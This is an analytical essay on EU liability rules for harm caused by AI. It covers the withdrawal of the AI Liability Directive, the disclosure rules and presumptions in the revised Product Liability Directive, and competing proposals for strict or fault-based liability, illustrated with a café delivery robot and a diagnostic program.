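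In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2023) called the proposals "two insufficiently coordinated directives" and the approach half-hearted, because it relied mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. The product liability proposal covered all software and harmonised the law fully, so member states could not depart from it. The AI Liability Directive covered only AI, left the claim itself to national law, and set a minimum that member states could exceed. The woman might therefore have sued the manufacturer and the café over the same accident under different presumptions.

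Hacker also thought the contrast between a fault-based directive and a supposedly strict one was fictional. He had a point, since a court deciding whether software was as safe as people could expect will often look at much the same evidence as a court deciding whether the developer was careful. He wanted a single regulation, with strict liability for some high-risk systems and general presumptions of fault, defect and causation for smaller companies and for AI that is not high-risk.

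### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, approved it on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

The European Commission gave "No foreseeable agreement" as its official reason in the annex to its work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025). It added only that it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose another type of approach. It used exactly the same words for an unrelated proposal on patents. The Commission did not say there that victims did not need easier proof, or that presumptions would not work.

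According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament was still working on the text. Its Legal Affairs Committee had held a hearing on 30 January 2025, and Axel Voss, the member in charge, planned to publish a draft report in June. The internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, but only in May, three months after the Commission's announcement.

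IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports a further reason from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, who argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. Hacker had a similar fear but concluded that the EU should harmonise more. A September 2024 study for the Parliament also recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on software liability to prevent fragmentation. Fragmentation is a reasonable worry but a weak argument for having no directive, since national rules on proof now differ without even a common minimum.

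### Which presumptions survive?

The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), contains disclosure rules and presumptions in Articles 9 and 10. These were Articles 8 and 9 in the Commission's proposal.

Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Under Article 10, she must in principle still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court presumes some of this in certain situations:

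- **Article 10(2), defect:** the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Article 10(3), causal link:** the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- **Article 10(4), defect, causal link or both:** the claimant faces excessive difficulties, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that what she is trying to prove is likely.

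The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but they would still help the woman considerably if she sued the manufacturer of a robot covered by the new rules. A robot that drives into a pedestrian in good light may well count as an obvious malfunction. A diagnostic program that misses a tumour is a harder case, because it may have worked as designed and still been wrong. The patient would have to rely on Article 10(4) instead.

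That provision's effect will depend on the country. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* points out that the claimant need only show that a defect was "likely". If courts read this as more likely than not, it will make little difference in Ireland, where claimants already win on that standard, but a large difference where judges normally want to be almost certain.

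The Expert Group's scheme was more generous to victims in two ways. Finding 15 would have reversed the burden of proving a defect without requiring the victim to show first that a defect was likely. Finding 22 applied even when no logs had been kept, whereas Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that recorded nothing has nothing to disclose. That manufacturer may still face a presumption under Article 10(2) if a safety rule required it to keep records.

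None of this helps the woman in her claim against the café, which used the robot but did not make it, or the job applicant rejected by a recruitment program. As Hacker noted, the AI Liability Directive might have covered financial loss and violations of fundamental rights, while the product rules are about death, injury, property and data. De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing had objected that the proposed product rules lost their connection to the idea of a product by trying to cover every liability issue with AI. Even so, the adopted directive leaves both claims to national rules of proof.

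## Should someone be liable without fault?

Under strict liability, the woman with the broken wrist would avoid most of the argument about brakes and software. She would only have to prove that the café's robot ran into her and what the injury cost her. The cause of the collision would matter later, if the café tried to recover its money from the manufacturer. But the café would also pay for accidents it could not have prevented, so lawmakers need a good reason to put liability on the café and a clear limit on which machines the rule covers.

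### The Expert Group's case

The Expert Group based its case for strict liability on equal treatment, because it did not think novelty was a good enough reason. Many countries already hold people liable without fault for the dangers of cars or aircraft, and the group argued that someone hurt by a comparably dangerous new machine should not be worse off. It therefore considered strict liability appropriate for technology that, for example, operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm (finding 9). The group had in mind vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed, though it gave no figures.

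The group saw less need for strict liability for smart-home appliances, or for surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place. These robots endanger few people, and those people usually have other protection, such as a contract or a workers' compensation scheme. By contrast, in one of the group's examples, a transport robot leaves the factory after its sensors malfunction and runs into a passer-by. The passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving that anyone was at fault.

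The experts disagreed at first about who should pay. As cars take over the driving, faulty technology will cause most accidents, and the producer can prevent those most cheaply. But the owner still decides when and where to use the car, and would pay for the producer's insurance through the purchase price anyway. They settled on the operator, who controls the risk and benefits from the operation (finding 10). If there are several operators, the one with more control should be liable (finding 11). The café is the "frontend operator" of its robot because it decides on the robot's use. A company that constantly updates the software and maps would be the "backend operator".

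That makes sense in principle, but a pedestrian can hardly tell which of the two has more control. The group therefore wanted legislators to specify in advance which operator is liable, where possible. For highly automated cars, this could be the provider that runs the system and registers the car.

Some existing defences would need to be reconsidered (finding 12). Several countries' traffic rules assume that a car has a driver, or excuse unavoidable accidents. Neither idea works well when the person in the front seat is really a passenger.

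Producers should be strictly liable for defective products and components, whether physical or digital (finding 13). This would include defects that appear after release, as long as the producer still controls the updates (finding 14). A robot manufacturer would have to pay if a faulty update caused the accident, or if it failed to supply a safety update it owed. The group also wanted to abolish the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Its reasoning was a little narrower than the finding, since it objected to the defence where it was predictable that something unforeseen might happen, as it usually will be with a system that keeps learning.

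Compulsory insurance is more suitable when harm is more frequent or severe and operators are less able to pay (finding 33). The group warned against requiring it automatically. If no insurer will cover an unfamiliar risk, requiring insurance effectively bans the technology. A cap on liability may make the risk insurable.

### The draft that De Bruyne and Dheu reviewed

In their May 2020 blog post, De Bruyne and Dheu discuss the Expert Group in only a few lines. They mention that the group supported strict liability for certain operators and for producers, and rejected legal personality for AI, but they don't say whether they agree. They treat the report as a Commission document, although the group was independent and spoke only for itself.

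They then summarise the Commission's ideas of February 2020. In the White Paper, the Commission acknowledged that it was unclear who was responsible for what, and that victims of AI deserved the same protection as victims of other technologies. In the accompanying report, it considered strict liability with compulsory insurance for systems with a "specific risk profile", and possibly making fault and causation easier to prove for the rest. It also suggested clarifying the Product Liability Directive. De Bruyne and Dheu find it strange that accountability was missing from the White Paper's requirements for high-risk systems.

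Most of the post is about the draft regulation in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which Voss (2020) wrote for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Voss thought existing law worked well except for claims against the deployer, the person who decides on the use of a system, controls its risk and benefits from it.

Deployers of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to insure themselves. An annex listed five types: drones, highly or fully automated vehicles, traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and machines that clean public places. A deployer would escape liability only in cases of force majeure or if the victim was solely or mainly to blame. Compensation would be capped at €10 million per incident for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, regardless of the number of victims.

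For all other systems, the deployer would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault, for instance by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. If a hacker caused the harm and could not be found or could not pay, the deployer would have to pay anyway. For that risk, the draft came close to strict liability.

It is unclear whether the café's robot would have counted as high-risk. The annex listed "autonomous robots" under the assistance sector, but a delivery robot seems to belong to transport. If the annex covered it, the woman would win without any dispute over fault. If not, the café could defend itself with good maintenance records.

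### Their four criticisms

De Bruyne and Dheu welcomed the draft, but objected that it proposed one framework for every sector, apparently without considering existing special liability rules. They thought a more granular approach might be better. For example, Voss wanted his regulation to prevail over conflicting national strict liability rules, so the victim of a self-driving car crash might have faced a liability cap that did not exist in national law. He let existing compulsory insurance count and agreed that sector-specific rules were preferable, but thought a common framework was also necessary.

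They also pointed out that the draft relied on national law for concepts such as "force majeure", "reasonable measures" and "due diligence", which undermined its aim of harmonising the law. This matters most for force majeure, the main defence for high-risk systems. Deployers could not simply blame the system's autonomous behaviour, but courts in different countries might disagree about whether to excuse a café whose robot had been hacked.

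Third, they criticized the draft for neglecting product liability. Voss considered the 1985 directive effective and left any changes to a separate review. De Bruyne and Dheu thought several amendments were necessary for claims to succeed.

Finally, they criticized the provisions themselves. The caps could be too low, given how severe the damage might be and how many parties it might involve. The annex left out healthcare, although the White Paper had named it as a sector with significant risks. The notion of deployer was broad and unclear, which could create legal uncertainty and expose people to too much liability.

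Voss left out healthcare because patients are usually known in advance and have agreed to the system's use, while a drone can fall on anybody. But a patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to a malfunction, and may find fault just as hard to prove as a passer-by does. The criticism of the word "deployer" is convincing. A passenger in a driverless taxi decides to use it, chooses the destination and benefits from the ride. Voss can hardly have meant to make her liable for a crash, but his definition does not clearly exclude her.

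### What the Parliament changed

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution with a revised version of the regulation attached. Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The European Parliament replaced the deployer with the frontend and backend operators, unless the backend operator was already covered by product liability. Each would be liable to the victim for the full amount, and they would then divide that amount according to their control over the risk. The woman would not have to work out who had more control, as she might under the Expert Group's finding 11. The Parliament also called for a revision of the Product Liability Directive, which answered the third criticism. It added significant immaterial harm to the harm covered, if it led to a verifiable economic loss.

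The annex was blank and no longer listed the five systems. The Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm, but said so only in the resolution, not in the articles of the proposed regulation.

The caps changed from an amount per incident to an amount per person, €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or immaterial harm. Two invented accidents involving personal injury show the effect:

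| | Draft, May 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One victim with a loss of €5 million | €5 million | €2 million |
| Twenty victims with losses of €1 million each | €500,000 each | €1 million each |

The new caps are better for the victims of a large accident but worse for one person who needs lifelong care. The Parliament removed the "maximum total amounts" but kept a clause that reduces everyone's compensation when the combined claims exceed them. Read literally, the clause could leave the twenty victims with €100,000 each. The recitals refer to the harm of a single person, so the figure in the table is more likely.

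The Commission did not take up strict liability for operators. Its 2022 proposal, since withdrawn, only made fault-based claims easier to prove.

### Choices that depend on each other

Strict liability is the second test case in Dheu and De Bruyne's 2023 article. It requires further choices, which the table illustrates with examples from the three EU texts. The list is not Dheu and De Bruyne's own.

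| Choice | Expert Group, 2019 | Draft, May 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Operator with more control | Deployer | Frontend and backend operators |
| For which systems? | Mainly those moving in public spaces | Five listed types | A list still to be drawn up |
| For which harms? | As under comparable strict rules | Death, injury, property damage | The same, plus some immaterial harm |
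| Is there a cap? | As under comparable strict rules | Per incident | Per person |
| Is insurance compulsory? | Only after careful analysis | Yes | Yes |

Some of these choices can cancel the benefit of strict liability. If the list leaves out pavement robots, the woman has to argue about fault again. If the café has no insurance, she may win her case and still not receive her money. A legislator also has to consider the cap and insurance together, because insurers may refuse to cover unlimited liability, while a low cap leaves the worst-injured victims without full compensation.

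Even a generous rule would help the woman more than a patient harmed by a diagnostic program, because the patient would still find it harder to prove causation.

### Is risk the right test?

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) argue in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the distinction between high and low risk is circular, because the expert group never specified how severe or frequent harm must be to count as high risk. Operators would not know which rule applied to them until a judge decided after an accident, unless there were a list of high-risk technologies, which would make the definition superfluous. There is also little data on how dangerous a new technology is, especially if it changes with every update.

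They see no good reason to focus on movement or public spaces either. A smart-home device can start a fire that kills the owner's guests, and trading or diagnostic software can do serious harm without moving. Limiting strict liability to severe harm also leaves people with small claims unprotected, even though they are the least likely to sue if they have to prove fault.

Bertolini and Episcopo also object to the group's reliance on rules of evidence. A company can avoid a reversal of the burden of proof by handing over its logs, but the victim then has to pay an expert to find and interpret the relevant data. Making operators liable alongside producers adds possible defendants, when the aim should be a single party for the victim to sue. They would prefer strict liability for one clearly identified party, chosen separately for each class of technology.

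This is similar to De Bruyne and Dheu's call for a more granular approach, and it would help victims. But legislators would have to keep writing new rules as new classes of technology appeared. A single defendant also has to be able to pay, so the proposal depends on insurance or a compensation fund. Bertolini and Episcopo see a larger role for such funds than the Expert Group did.

Bertolini's 2025 study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee again supports strict liability with a single responsible operator, this time for high-risk AI systems. By then, the AI Act listed high-risk uses, which reduces the uncertainty. But that list serves a different purpose and includes recruitment programs, which rarely injure anyone, so a legislator who borrowed it would still have to decide which harms to compensate.

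Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability—do we need a new regime?*, would base the liability rule on what the victim has lost rather than on how risky the technology is. Writing about England and Wales, they want strict liability for injury and death, because the consequences can be catastrophic and victims often have no insurance. They would have a separate fault-based rule for harm to dignity, privacy or reputation. For property damage and other losses they would keep the existing law, partly because most property claims come from insurers who have already paid the owner.

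Their approach avoids having to list dangerous systems, but the victim would still have to show that the AI was defective, meaning that it failed to perform its expected function properly and this made damage likely or more likely. Soyer and Tettenborn would also keep the defence for undiscoverable defects for as long as product liability law allows it. The woman might therefore need evidence about the robot's software, which she would not need under the Parliament's rule for high-risk systems.

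Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep fault as the general rule. Wu distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and argues that calling an activity "high-risk" does not by itself justify strict liability. Wu would make fault easier to prove through transparency duties and disclosure of evidence, but would not take presumptions of fault too far. This approach would protect a careful café from paying for something it could not control. But it would offer the woman little if even complete records couldn't explain why the software failed, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues expected such cases.

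The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for machines that move around in public. Someone hit by one can see what hit her, had no chance to negotiate beforehand, and would benefit from a similar rule if a car had hit her. These reasons apply less well to software that gives advice, although its mistakes may be just as serious.

### Software, defects and the revised directive

De Bruyne and Dheu ended their 2020 post by asking whether software is a product and when exactly an AI system is defective. The European Parliament and Council settled the first question in 2024, when they adopted the revised Product Liability Directive. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, whether it is built into a robot or supplied on its own. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

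The second answer is less complete. Article 7 keeps the old test, which is the safety people are entitled to expect, and adds the safety the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning, how other products likely to be used with it could foreseeably affect it, and cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer will therefore find it hard to argue that its robot became dangerous only because of what it learned after sale.

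The directive does not specify how safe an AI system must be. Suppose a diagnostic program misses one tumour in twenty, fewer than most doctors miss but more than a rival program does. The rival's better record does not by itself make the first program defective. A court would still have to decide how many missed tumours patients should expect.

The result on updates is close to the Expert Group's finding 14. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after sale from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. However, manufacturers can still use the defence for undiscoverable defects, although member states may exclude it under certain conditions.

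The directive compensates only natural persons. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data, but not to the defective product itself. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If the robot had also smashed a van that a courier used only for work, the courier could not claim for it. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive.

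According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Belgium must update the product liability chapter of its new Civil Code. If a country is late, someone injured there by a newly marketed product normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and must instead ask the court to interpret the old national rules in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.
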